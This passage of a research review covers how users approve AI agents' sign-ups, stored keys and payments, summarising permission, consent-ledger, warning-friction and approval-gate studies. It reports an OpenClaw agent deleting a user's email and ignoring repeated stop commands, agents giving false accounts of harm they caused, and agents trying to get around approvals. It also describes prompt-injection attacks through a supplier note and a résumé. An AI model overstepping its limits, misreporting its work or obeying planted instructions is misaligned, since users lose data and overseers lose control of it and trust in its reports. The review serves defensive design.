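Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 scripted sequences of tool calls, containing 3,538 calls. In 203 sequences, every call stayed within what the user had approved. In 640, a call crossed an approved boundary, and in 141, a call broke a "never" rule. ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of the calls. It let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those it should have stopped.

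ConLeash did less well when judged on whole traces. It got every call right in 82.6% of traces that used several tool servers, and in 73.9% of those that tested a "never" rule. For example, it could not enforce the rule "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it had no way to distinguish internal from external email addresses.

A language model wrote the traces, and the researchers checked them. The correct answers came from simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure, so the 98.2% result is good evidence that the program follows its rules, but little evidence of whether those rules match what people want. Only two traces involved financial operations, and both were harmless.

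A language model also assigns the four labels to each call, and sometimes labels similar calls differently. Only the comparison that follows is deterministic, so ConLeash doesn't quite close the gap that Michael and Roesner found. The comparison takes 8.2 milliseconds, but labelling takes 4.69 seconds per call unless the system prepares the labels in advance.

In a second test, Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. By their definition, 291 of the 1,435 calls crossed a boundary that the user had approved. ConLeash detected 278 of them. An ordinary "always allow" for each tool detected none, and Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped six, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer checks for dangerous actions rather than departures from earlier approvals. The test doesn't show how many of the 291 crossings the developers would have minded. Prompting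 for all of them would have interrupted about one call in five.

Sixteen people then tried ConLeash in one-hour video sessions. Each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual prompts, which offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". Before starting, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Participants chose it in 13.3% of their decisions with the usual prompts. With ConLeash, where every "Always Allow" had a boundary, they chose it in 46.3%, and their earlier approvals covered 41.9% of the tool calls.

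Participants also wrote 48 "never" rules for three more tasks, including one in which a shopping agent had to get explicit permission before paying. ConLeash enforced 45 of them but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

The study had few participants, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. One of the researchers moderated each session, which may have made participants more polite about the new design. The published results cover which options people chose and how they rated the prompts, but not how many of the excessive calls they refused. That gap matters because someone who grants even a narrow permission for an unwanted act has still allowed it.

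### Rules that people write in advance

In Yan's August 2026 experiment with 113 non-developers, one group judged every action, a second had a model handle some, and a third, of 35 people, set standing rules first. The third group chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

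The people who set rules then supervised the same scripted day as the other two groups. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person got through. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

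Setting rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. Because writing the rules also took time, the total time fell only from 142 seconds to 129, a difference that could easily be chance.

Of the 140 rules the 35 people set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The table shows what happened to the 245 overreaching actions (seven for each person) under these rules.

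| Rule | Overreaching actions covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

A person had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. The "allow" rules alone can't account for the weaker protection. Even if the 15 actions they allowed had been blocked, the total blocked would have been 112 of 245, or 45.7%, compared with 59.6% for the people who judged every action.

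Participants approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions under an "ask" rule, compared with 40.3% for people who judged every action. Selection could explain part of this difference, since people who felt most strongly about an action may have chosen "never" and so not seen the request. But selection can't explain the overall result, because the rule-setting group's total also includes the actions their "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data don't show whether this is true, although participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

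Few participants used "never", even where it would have blocked only overreaching actions. Both of the actions that accessed private information overreached, but only ten people chose "never" for them, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known this in advance, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. Some participants also changed their minds. There were 56 overreaching actions where the rule was "ask" but the participant had answered "never" to a matching question before the task. Participants approved 24 of them.

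More than half of the rule-setting group joined during later recruitment, when Yan assigned people only to that group, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. In the original random sample, which had only 16 people who set rules, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

No participant set a rule about credentials or identity, which is an important limit for Ana's case. Yan's classification of tools includes both, but the four rules in the experiment don't. The spending rule comes closest to covering payment from a wallet, and the rule on sending information comes closest to covering disclosure of an email address. Neither rule covers opening an account or keeping a secret.

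A real product would also have to recognise which actions each rule covers. The experiment avoided this problem by assigning every action to a category beforehand. In a separate test of software that categorises tools, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The software categorises tools by their descriptions rather than categorising individual calls, so it would put a general tool for running shell commands in the same category whether the agent used it to test a program or to sign Ana up.

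### Do the two studies disagree?

Participants in Li and colleagues' ConLeash study liked limited permissions and used them often, while Yan's participants got less protection from rules than from approving every action. These findings need not conflict, because the studies measured different outcomes in different people. Li and colleagues asked people who already used AI assistants, nine of them daily, to choose a limit as they considered a specific call. Yan asked people from outside the software industry to choose an answer for a whole category of actions before they had seen any of the day's actions.

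Li and colleagues' results are evidence that people will choose a narrow permission if the host offers one at the right moment, and that software can then hold an agent to it fairly well. They don't show that people refuse acts they don't want. Yan's results are evidence that broad rules written in advance tend to become "ask" rules, which can leave people with less protection than approving every action. Yan didn't test narrow rules, so the results don't show that those fail.

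Yan suggests that a host could detect repeated approvals for the same recipient and propose an "allow" rule for that recipient only, while still requiring approval for new ones. ConLeash does something similar. I would trust such a rule more for repeated payments to one company than for sign-ups, because approvals for five companies give the host almost no information about a sixth.

Hosts could also predict what a user would say instead of using rules. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what influences people's permission decisions and built an assistant that predicts later ones. Li and colleagues object that a prediction can't guarantee a limit that must always hold. Predictions seem useful for deciding which request to show first, or for suggesting a rule that Ana can confirm. But a wrong guess about a sign-up would give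 her details to a company that may keep them.

### "Never", "ask" or a bounded "allow"

Neither study covered decisions about whether to open an account, save a new API key or create a wallet, so the choices below are based mainly on how those actions work.

| Act | Never | Ask | Bounded allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering with a service | Sending identity documents, or signing up while nobody is available to answer | Each new company | Free accounts with named companies until a set date |
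| Storing a credential | Saving it in the conversation or an unprotected file | Using it for another project, or keeping it for longer | Keeping it in a keychain or broker for one project until a set date |
| Creating and using a wallet | Reading an existing wallet's seed phrase, or letting the agent raise its own limits | Adding money, or paying a new recipient | Payments to a named recipient within a cap and an expiry date |

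"Ask" is the best setting for registration, because only Ana knows whether she wants to deal with a particular company. "Never" is a good choice for someone who rarely needs new accounts, since registering by hand is only a small inconvenience. A developer comparing ten data services could reasonably list them, give the agent a separate email address and let it open free accounts on those services for a week.

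An "allow" with set limits works well for the stored key. Once Ana has agreed to a page that updates every night, asking her each time if it may use its key would only teach her to press "yes". The host should enforce the ban on unprotected files itself rather than leave it for Ana to set.

The agent can create an empty wallet without asking Ana, as long as it does so safely. She should approve the $50 as a single transfer, then give one approval, with set limits, for the small payments that follow.

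In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required, so Yan suggests letting users make a one-time exception. An exception for one sign-up seems harmless if the rule still applies to the next company. I wouldn't offer one for seed phrases, because the agent would still control the accounts after the user restored the rule.

The host also has to decide how to apply an "ask" rule when the user is away. Suppose the data service closes at 3 a.m. and the agent finds another it could sign up for. If Ana's rule is "ask", the request should wait until she wakes up, even though the page will show yesterday's prices until then.

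## What an approval request should show

Suppose Ana wakes up to a request from her agent to sign up for another data service. If the request shows only a shell command, she can't tell what she would be agreeing to.

### Commands and their effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent with its approval requests switched off.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from GitHub, where programmers report software faults.

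Problems with user review were among the causes in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without a request, and in 31, the request showed too little for the user to judge the action (some reports had both problems). In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex shows her a line of code that checks whether the file exists, makes the change and searches for both words. A short command can reveal just as little. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever setup.py contains.

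These counts help explain why people switch approval requests off, since someone who can't understand the requests gets little from answering them. The counts don't measure how often requests fail, because nobody files a report about a deletion that a request prevented.

One remedy is to show users a command's effects before they become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user sees a list of files that the agent added, changed or deleted, and doesn't have to interpret the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which an approver judges each command by its effects in a sandbox and the system undoes the effects of any blocked command.

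This would work well for Ana's saved API key, because the list would include a new file with a secret in it. It wouldn't work for the sign-up, because a trial run that reached the data service would open the account, and one without internet access would produce only an error. YoloFS has the same problem with secrets, since reading a file can't be undone, so it prompts the user before the agent reads anything sensitive. For a sign-up, the host has to hold the web request and describe its contents: the company's address, Ana's email address and the field that accepts the terms.

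### When a harmless step completes a forbidden job

An approval request can describe an action exactly and still not tell the user enough to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from one supplier contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But sending the file would violate her instruction, because the agent put the raw rows in it several steps earlier.

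Ana could face the same problem. Suppose she has told her agent never to give out her email address and has approved several product lists for the data service. If the agent copies its settings into the next list, the request to send that list will look like the ones she approved.

Even when nobody is hiding anything, approvals that each look modest can also combine to give a program more power than the user expects. For example, a free account, a stored key and a $50 wallet together let a program buy data in Ana's name every night while she sleeps.

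Hossain and colleagues designed an approval request, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to show such connections. It has four principles:

1. Restate the user's words. The request quotes her original instruction exactly, so she doesn't have to remember it.
2. Show the exact act. The tool, file and recipient come from a record of the agent's actual calls, and the agent doesn't get to paraphrase them. (Making sure that the host then runs that same act is a separate problem.)
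3. State the combined consequence. A single statement connects the pending act to the earlier steps that matter. In the invoice case, it tells the user that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor.
4. Link each claim to evidence. The user can open the recorded events behind the statement, and any gap in the record appears as a gap.

The second principle matters because agents' accounts of their own work are unreliable. Some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describe how the agent reacted to the harm. In those reports, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11% made false claims about the harm.

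To state a consequence, the ledger has to know where each file came from. Whenever the agent writes a file, a tracker records everything that went into it:

ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ancestry(input 2) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input *k*)

Here ∪ combines the lists and ⊇ means "includes at least". If the agent reads Ana's settings file while writing a product list, the settings file becomes an ancestor of the product list, even if her email address doesn't appear there. This will cause some needless warnings, but sensitive data won't silently drop out of the ledger.

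### The test with 80 volunteers

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four kinds of request. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about email, shared documents or purchasing, 960 in all. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, and neither was labeled to show whether the action was a violation.

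| Request | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

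Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Moving from the plain prompt to the full log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and rearranging the same facts into a ledger cut them by another 8.3. The second reduction may be partly or wholly due to chance. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated the ledger's effect at −7.9 points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8, so the ledger may prevent many more unsafe approvals than the log or cause a few more.

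There is slightly better evidence that people decide faster with the ledger than with the log. But people took about twice as long with either one as with the plain prompt, and found both more demanding.

The ledger did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. They approved 7 of 30 with the log and the same number with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain, and suggest showing the steps one by one. Ana's money would follow a chain like this, from her main account to a new wallet, then to a key with limited powers and finally to the data service.

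Only 20 people used each type of request, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. A bigger limitation is that half the actions in the study were unsafe. Suppose Ana answers 1,000 requests, of which only ten are unsafe, and behaves like the volunteers. With the plain prompt, she approves five or six of the unsafe actions and refuses about 83 harmless ones. With the ledger, she approves two or three unsafe actions and refuses about 140 harmless ones. The ledger also takes her almost five hours longer if each answer takes the median time. She would probably become less careful with either as she got used to the requests.

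Detailed requests aren't worth the extra time for everyday shell commands. For a dozen sign-ups a year, though, the extra time comes to less than four minutes, and a mistaken approval can leave Ana with an account she never wanted. A host should therefore save detailed requests for actions like sign-ups.

The volunteers also had accurate statements. In a separate test, the software behind the ledger had to find 120 violations on its own. It caught 107, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. For violations that depended on earlier steps, it caught 86.2% with complete records and 63.8% when some records were missing. A company that adds a ledger to an agent with incomplete records will get worse results than the volunteers did.

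### Requests for Ana's account, key and wallet

The requests below are illustrations, and nobody has tested them. Prices Example is an invented company.

A poor request for the sign-up would be "Run curl -d @signup.json api.prices.example/agents?" (curl is a common program for sending web requests). It shows where the request will go, but Ana's email address and the acceptance of terms are inside a file that she can't see. A better one would be:

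> Open an account with Prices Example (prices.example)?
>
> You asked for "a page that tracks prices at several online shops". Your agent has not contacted this company before.
>
> - The company receives: ana@example.com and the name "Ana's assistant"
> - Terms: you accept its customer terms (open)
> - New key: the host stores it, and the model doesn't see it
> - Spending limit: $0, with no payment method attached
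> - Expiry: the account ends after five days unless you confirm by email
> - To undo: you can press "block" in the company's email, but the company may keep your email address
> - If you refuse: the company receives nothing. The agent claims it can track three of the four shops without an account.

For the API key, a poor request would be "Save changes to .env?", which uses the usual name for a settings file and doesn't mention a secret. A better one would be:

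> Let the price tracker keep your Prices Example key until 6 November?
>
> - Sent to: prices.example only, with each price request
> - Storage: this laptop's keychain
> - New terms: none
> - Spending limit: the 50 free credits; the key can't buy more
> - Ends: the host revokes the key on 6 November. It stops working sooner if you don't confirm the account.
> - To undo: you can revoke the key on the company's settings page. Deleting the copy on this laptop doesn't cancel it.
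> - If you refuse: the agent collects today's prices, then the host revokes the key. The page won't update at night.

The host should ask this before it sends the registration, since the service's reply will contain the key.

A poor request for the wallet would be "Sign transaction 0xa9059cbb…?" A better one would be:

> Put $50 in a new wallet and let the price tracker spend from it?
>
> - Pays: Prices Example only (full address, to compare with the company's payment page)
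> - Spending limit: $5 a day and $35 in total, fees included
> - Ends: 6 November
> - Terms: the company gives no refunds
> - Others can see: the transfer from your main account, on a public ledger
> - Storage: your wallet app keeps the main key. The price tracker gets a limited key in this laptop's keychain.
> - To undo: cancel the limited key and move the remaining money. You can't reverse payments already made.
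> - If you refuse: no money moves, and the price tracker stops when the free credits run out

This request shows the transfer and the permission to spend together so that Ana can see their combined effect. It should still let her answer each one separately, since she might want to fund the wallet now and decide about the price tracker later.

The lines about undoing address a concern that Salerno and colleagues found among software practitioners, who care whether they can undo an action and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

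Sources other than the agent should supply most of these lines. The host can copy the recipient and the data from the pending web request, and the wallet can supply the spending limit. But often only the agent can report what it will do if Ana refuses, so the sign-up request labels that line as the agent's claim.

The agent shouldn't write its own case for approval either. *SCOPE* (2026), which evaluates mobile apps' explanations for their permission requests, cites research in which people were 12% more likely to grant a permission when they saw a reason for it. Developers write these reasons themselves, and another study it cites found vague and misleading ones in iPhone apps' requests to track users. A language model can write a persuasive reason for almost any request. Quoting Ana's own words gives her the context without adding an argument for approval.

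People may not read all eight lines of the request. A designer could put the question, the data and the spending limit at the top and let Ana open the rest. That would save her time, but it might also hide a line that would have changed her mind. Only a test could settle which lines people need to see immediately.

### Typing a name or waiting

A host can also deliberately slow down approval. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) reviewed 24 papers and found 73 designs that deliberately interrupt people. Most of them ask the user to contribute something, restrict access or change what the system displays. A host could ask the user to contribute by typing the company's name, or restrict access by forcing a delay.

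The best evidence on both predates AI agents. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, hired people online to review games. The last game appeared to need extra software, which people could install or decline through a fake system message. The message listed the publisher as Microsoft for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. In a second experiment, the request was for either a harmless permission or access to every file on the computer.

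Some people saw an ordinary message. Others had to wait five seconds while a highlight moved to the important text, or had to retype that text with copy and paste disabled.

| | Ordinary message | Five-second delay | Retyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | 53 of 87 (61%) | 30 of 96 (31%) | 31 of 96 (32%) |
| Did so and couldn't identify the publisher afterwards | 44 of 87 (51%) | 14 of 96 (15%) | 8 of 96 (8%) |
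| Installed from Microsoft | 64 of 101 (63%) | 56 of 94 (60%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |
| Granted access to all files | 41 of 81 (51%) | 10 of 37 (27%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Granted the harmless permission | 47 of 82 (57%) | 13 of 36 (36%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

In the first experiment, retyping roughly halved unsafe installations and hardly affected safe ones. Of the 31 people who retyped the false name and installed anyway, 23 could identify it afterwards, compared with nine of the 53 who saw the ordinary message. Some people who had noticed the odd name in earlier trials said they trusted their antivirus software. Installing for that reason is questionable, but it is closer to consent than clicking without looking.

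In the second experiment, retyping almost eliminated the dangerous grants, but it also put most people off granting a harmless permission. Doubling the delay to ten seconds reduced safe and dangerous grants about equally, so the extra wait didn't help people tell the two apart. The groups were small, and most of the differences from the ordinary message were not statistically reliable.

In a third experiment, people repeatedly dismissed the same box for about two and a half minutes. Then one line of its text changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. The first time the instruction appeared, 14% of those with the ordinary box obeyed it, compared with 59% of those who had to wait and about 73% of those who had to retype the line. People with the ordinary box had seen it more often because they could dismiss it faster, but the share who obeyed was still 13% in a group that saw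 it only 22 times.

In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues reran this experiment a year later and varied the amount of repetition. With an ordinary box, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third as repetition increased. Some of the special designs also became less effective, but the two that made people interact with the changed text did not. The task involved no real risk and lasted minutes rather than months.

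Extra clicks do much less. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, by Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, measured responses to 130,754 real browser warnings in August 2013. Some Chrome users saw a copy of Firefox's warning, which took two clicks to dismiss. Of those who made the first click, 98% made the second. The copy reduced the share of people who continued to the site from 67.9% to 56.1%, but the researchers attribute this to its wording, layout or default button. Firefox's real warning had a further step with more technical information, and 15% of people turned back there. Adding a picture of a policeman to Chrome's own warning made no useful difference.

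Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tried a small extra box that only asked people to look at the publisher's name. Of the 97 people who got it with the false name, 45 installed the software without being able to identify the publisher, hardly better than with the ordinary message. Friction seems to work when it directs people to the fact they need. If Ana has to type "prices.example" instead of "CONFIRM", she has to look at the domain, and she might notice that the agent has picked a different ending from the one she wanted, as happened with superseal.club.

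Typing a company's name won't tell her whether the company is honest, though, and an impostor can choose a name that is easy to type. Too much friction is also a problem. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes research on chatbots in which too little friction left people skimming and too much became a burden. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) notes that making people reason before they see an AI's recommendation can reduce their reliance on bad advice, but often makes the system less pleasant to use. An agent's user can avoid the burden by disabling approval requests, which would leave her worse off than a plain prompt would.

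It therefore seems reasonable to make Ana type the domain when she opens an account with a new company, or the amount when she moves money to a new wallet. She should never have to type either for a payment within limits she has already approved.

### The risk of a convincing summary

People who read a clear request may also believe they have checked something when they have only read about it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of an agent's work to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people used it to look for errors in the agent's answers. They found errors about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old display.

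With only twelve people, these estimates are rough. Earlier studies in the same project suggest an explanation. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. In one session, an agent ordering pizza reported it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

Security warnings often increased people's trust in compromised agents in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), apparently because people took the warnings as a sign of openness. The study gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, to do with agents that an attacker had compromised, for example through a misleading note hidden in a résumé. Only 8.6% noticed an attack. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to check.

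Checking more carefully doesn't help if people check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although they caught far more defects in some tasks than in others.

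In the ledger study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log, but every statement they saw was correct. Hossain and colleagues call a summary of consequences "a new point of trust", and they want a follow-up study to test whether people notice false or incomplete summaries. Until someone does that study, nobody knows whether Ana would notice a mistake in the ledger.

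Links to evidence help only if Ana can check them in a few seconds. That's enough time to compare a domain with the one in her browser or open the exact data the agent wants to send, but not to audit a list of forty recorded events. The host should also mark missing information as unknown. If it can't find out what Prices Example charges after the free credits run out, the request should read "Price after 50 credits: unknown". Ana could then send the agent to find out before she decides.

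## Making an approval binding

A clear request helps Ana decide, but her answer protects her only if the agent can't act without it. In February 2026, for example, an agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, even though she had told it to wait.

### An instruction to ask first

Yue had tried OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it her real inbox. In a post that Willison reproduces, she recalls telling it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. In her screenshot of the chat, she asks the agent what it is doing and then tells it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., while it keeps running commands to clear out old messages.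 She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Yue blames the loss of her instruction on compaction, in which the host replaces older messages in a long conversation with a summary. According to OpenClaw's documentation, compaction changes only what the model sees next, and the full conversation stays on disk. Her instruction was therefore probably still on her computer, but no program was using it to block deletions. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages she sent after the deletions began.

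*The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". That seems harsh, because her instruction was clear. Its weakness was that it relied entirely on the model to obey it.

Afterwards, according to the personal website VelvetShark, the agent wrote itself a rule to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. OpenClaw's documentation now describes keeping a copy of the user's current request in the summary. Both measures make the model less likely to overlook an instruction, but neither stops it from emptying the inbox if it still overlooks or misreads one.

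A gate, by contrast, is a program outside the model that blocks an action until it has a valid approval, as Claude Code's permission box does for shell commands. If Yue had put a gate in front of every deletion, the agent couldn't have deleted her email without her approval, even if it had forgotten her instruction completely. She wouldn't have needed a separate prompt for each message either, since a gate can list the proposed deletions for her to review together.

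### How a gate works

1. The agent proposes an act with all its arguments, such as the web address, the data and the price.
2. The gate stores an exact copy where the agent can't change it, and calculates a fingerprint of that copy.
3. The gate shows the person the stored details and waits.
4. The person answers. The gate attaches a "yes" to that fingerprint and gives it an expiry time.
5. Just before acting, the gate checks the approval again.
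6. If the check succeeds, the gate marks the approval as used, carries out the act and reports the result to the agent.

The check in step 5 has three conditions, and the act runs only if all of them hold:

fingerprint(pending act) = fingerprint(approved act), and time now < expiry time, and previous uses = 0

A gate can avoid most mismatches by running its own stored copy of the request. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a sample program for approving expenses checks and stores an expense, waits for a person's answer, and then processes the stored copy. Nobody supplies the amount again, so it can't change during the wait.

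The gate also has to be the only way to perform the act. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by product manager Vivek Vuppala, gives the hypothetical example of an employee, Emily, who asks a company assistant for permission to view a customer's dashboard. The assistant can submit a request, but only a separate service can grant access, using a credential that the assistant never sees. That service takes the details from the stored record, even if the assistant supplies different ones. It also checks that Emily still works with that customer, and pauses if she has moved to another account since she asked. The fingerprint would still match in that case, because her request has not changed.

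Agents sometimes try to get around an approval, so the service should refuse any unapproved action, regardless of why the agent attempted it. For Yue, this would have meant keeping her email credential away from the agent. A broker can also enforce approval by holding API keys and using them only after the user approves.

An approved action can happen twice, because a gate that gets no reply may retry and open a second account. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry returns the original tracking number and creates nothing new. If a service doesn't support this, the gate has to check whether the account exists before it retries.

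### Refusal, silence and change

| What happens | What the gate should do |
|---|---|
| Ana refuses | Close the request, tell the agent, and reject the same proposal if the agent submits it again |
| Ana doesn't answer | Do nothing except remind her, and close the request at its deadline |
| Ana approves, but the approval expires before the act runs | Ask her again |
| An argument changes after she approves | Hold the act, show her what changed and ask for a new decision |
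| The act runs but the reply gets lost | Retry under the same request number, or check the result first |

An unanswered request must never count as approval. Cloudflare's sample waits seven days for an answer and then stops with an error. Another part of the sample sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the request to a manager after 24. Escalation suits a company's expenses, but Ana has no manager, and nobody else should be able to accept a contract for her.

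A request for approval can stay open longer than the approval itself should last. Ana can take days to answer without any risk, because the agent can't take the requested action until she approves it. Once she has said yes, a short limit is safer. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, suggests that a permission lasting five minutes is easier to audit than one lasting all afternoon.

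A short time limit doesn't replace the check on the arguments. In Tsipursky's example, an employee approves an order for machinery, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. Tsipursky would cancel the approval whenever the supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions change materially.

European payment rules already tie approval to the details of a payment. Gervais explains in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask* that, for remote electronic payments within the rules' scope, the payer must be told the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either one makes the code invalid.

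### Did a person answer?

In Cloudflare's sample, the function that approves an expense takes the approver's name from whatever program calls it. That is fine for a demonstration, but a real product needs to check who is calling. Vuppala points out that the approval record is meaningless if the agent can give the approval itself.

The simplest check is a signed-in session. Ana has already logged in, so the gate treats an answer from her browser as hers. Vuppala thinks this may be enough for routine requests, but for riskier ones he wants something the agent can't produce.

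One option is a passkey or security key, which can hold a private key that signs a one-time message from the service. WebAuthn, the web standard for both, distinguishes "user presence", which usually means a touch, from "user verification", which requires a PIN, password or biometric check. If the one-time message includes the fingerprint of the stored act, the signature covers only that act, but it doesn't show that the screen described the act accurately.

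The gate can also send the request to a separate device. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, describe a standard for this, known as CIBA. Applied to Ana, it would go like this:

1. The gate sends her identity provider (the company that manages her sign-in) a request containing her email address or another hint about who she is.
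2. The provider returns a request number immediately and contacts her phone.
3. She signs in on the phone and accepts or refuses.
4. The gate collects the result by asking the provider repeatedly or by waiting for a notification. Alternatively, the provider can send the result directly.

The request can include a short message that appears on both devices, so Ana can check that they're handling the same transaction. The request can also require a secret code before the provider contacts her phone. Some products allow only a very short message. Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs* limits it to eight letters, digits, underscores or hyphens, so "prices.example" wouldn't fit.

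A matching message on both screens is also weak evidence that Ana compared them. Gervais reports that NIST, the US standards agency, no longer accepts sign-in prompts that ask people to compare codes and approve, because people may approve without comparing. CIBA is therefore more useful for keeping Ana's answer separate from the agent's computer than for making her check carefully.

IBM describes a workflow with Auth0 and the security-key maker Yubico that combines both methods. The approver receives a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" through CIBA and, for high-risk actions, must also tap a security key. IBM calls this clear proof that a specific, verified person authorized the action, but a tap alone doesn't prove who approved it, because anyone holding the key can tap it.

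Biometric checks compare a face or fingerprint with an earlier sample. A match doesn't by itself show that a living person was present at the time, so some systems add a liveness check. Passing that check may still not show intent, since a phone's front camera can capture a face during ordinary use. NIST therefore also requires a deliberate step, such as tapping a button. Gervais stresses, however, that intending to sign in is different from approving a particular act.

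| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in session | The answer came from a browser or app where Ana had signed in | Whether Ana or a program answered |
| Touch on a security key | Somebody touched a key registered to Ana | Who touched it |
| Passkey with a PIN or fingerprint | Somebody unlocked a passkey registered to Ana | Whether the screen described the act accurately |
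| CIBA request | Somebody who could sign in as Ana answered on another device | Whether that person compared the two devices |
| Face match with a liveness check | A living person who matches Ana's enrolled face was probably at the camera | Whether she meant to approve this act |

None of these checks proves that Ana understood what she approved. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and a passkey would only have confirmed that they were present.

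Some companies now also try to detect whether a user is being pressured. The Paypers' *Veriff launches Presence Verification tool* describes software that checks a session's video and sound for signs of coaching or forced compliance, and reports the company's claim that it is more than 98% accurate. That accuracy is less useful if coercion is rare. If coercion happens in one session in 1,000 and the software correctly classifies 98% of both coerced and ordinary sessions, it will raise about 20 false alarms for each real case it catches.

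### The Human Approval and Presence Specification

On 17 September 2026, iProov, a company that sells face verification, published an experimental proposal called the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS). iProov released it under an open licence, with test data and a partial reference implementation, and invited criticism.

HAPS has four steps. The organization pauses the agent's action, shows a person exactly what the agent would do, obtains proof that the person is present and approves, and verifies that proof before letting the action proceed. The organization chooses which actions need these steps and can choose the kind of proof, because HAPS doesn't require a face check.

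Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes HAPS as binding "a provider’s assertion of human presence and approval to a machine-readable action". Because this is an assertion, the organization can verify that the provider vouched for the act, but it has to trust the provider that a person was present and approved it. Two products that follow HAPS could therefore offer very different levels of assurance.

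iProov launched its own service on 22 October. When a company's policy requires approval, the service shows the act to a named person, who completes a face check if they approve. iProov then issues a signed credential that works once, for that act only. If the amount or destination of a payment changes, the credential no longer matches and the payment doesn't go through.

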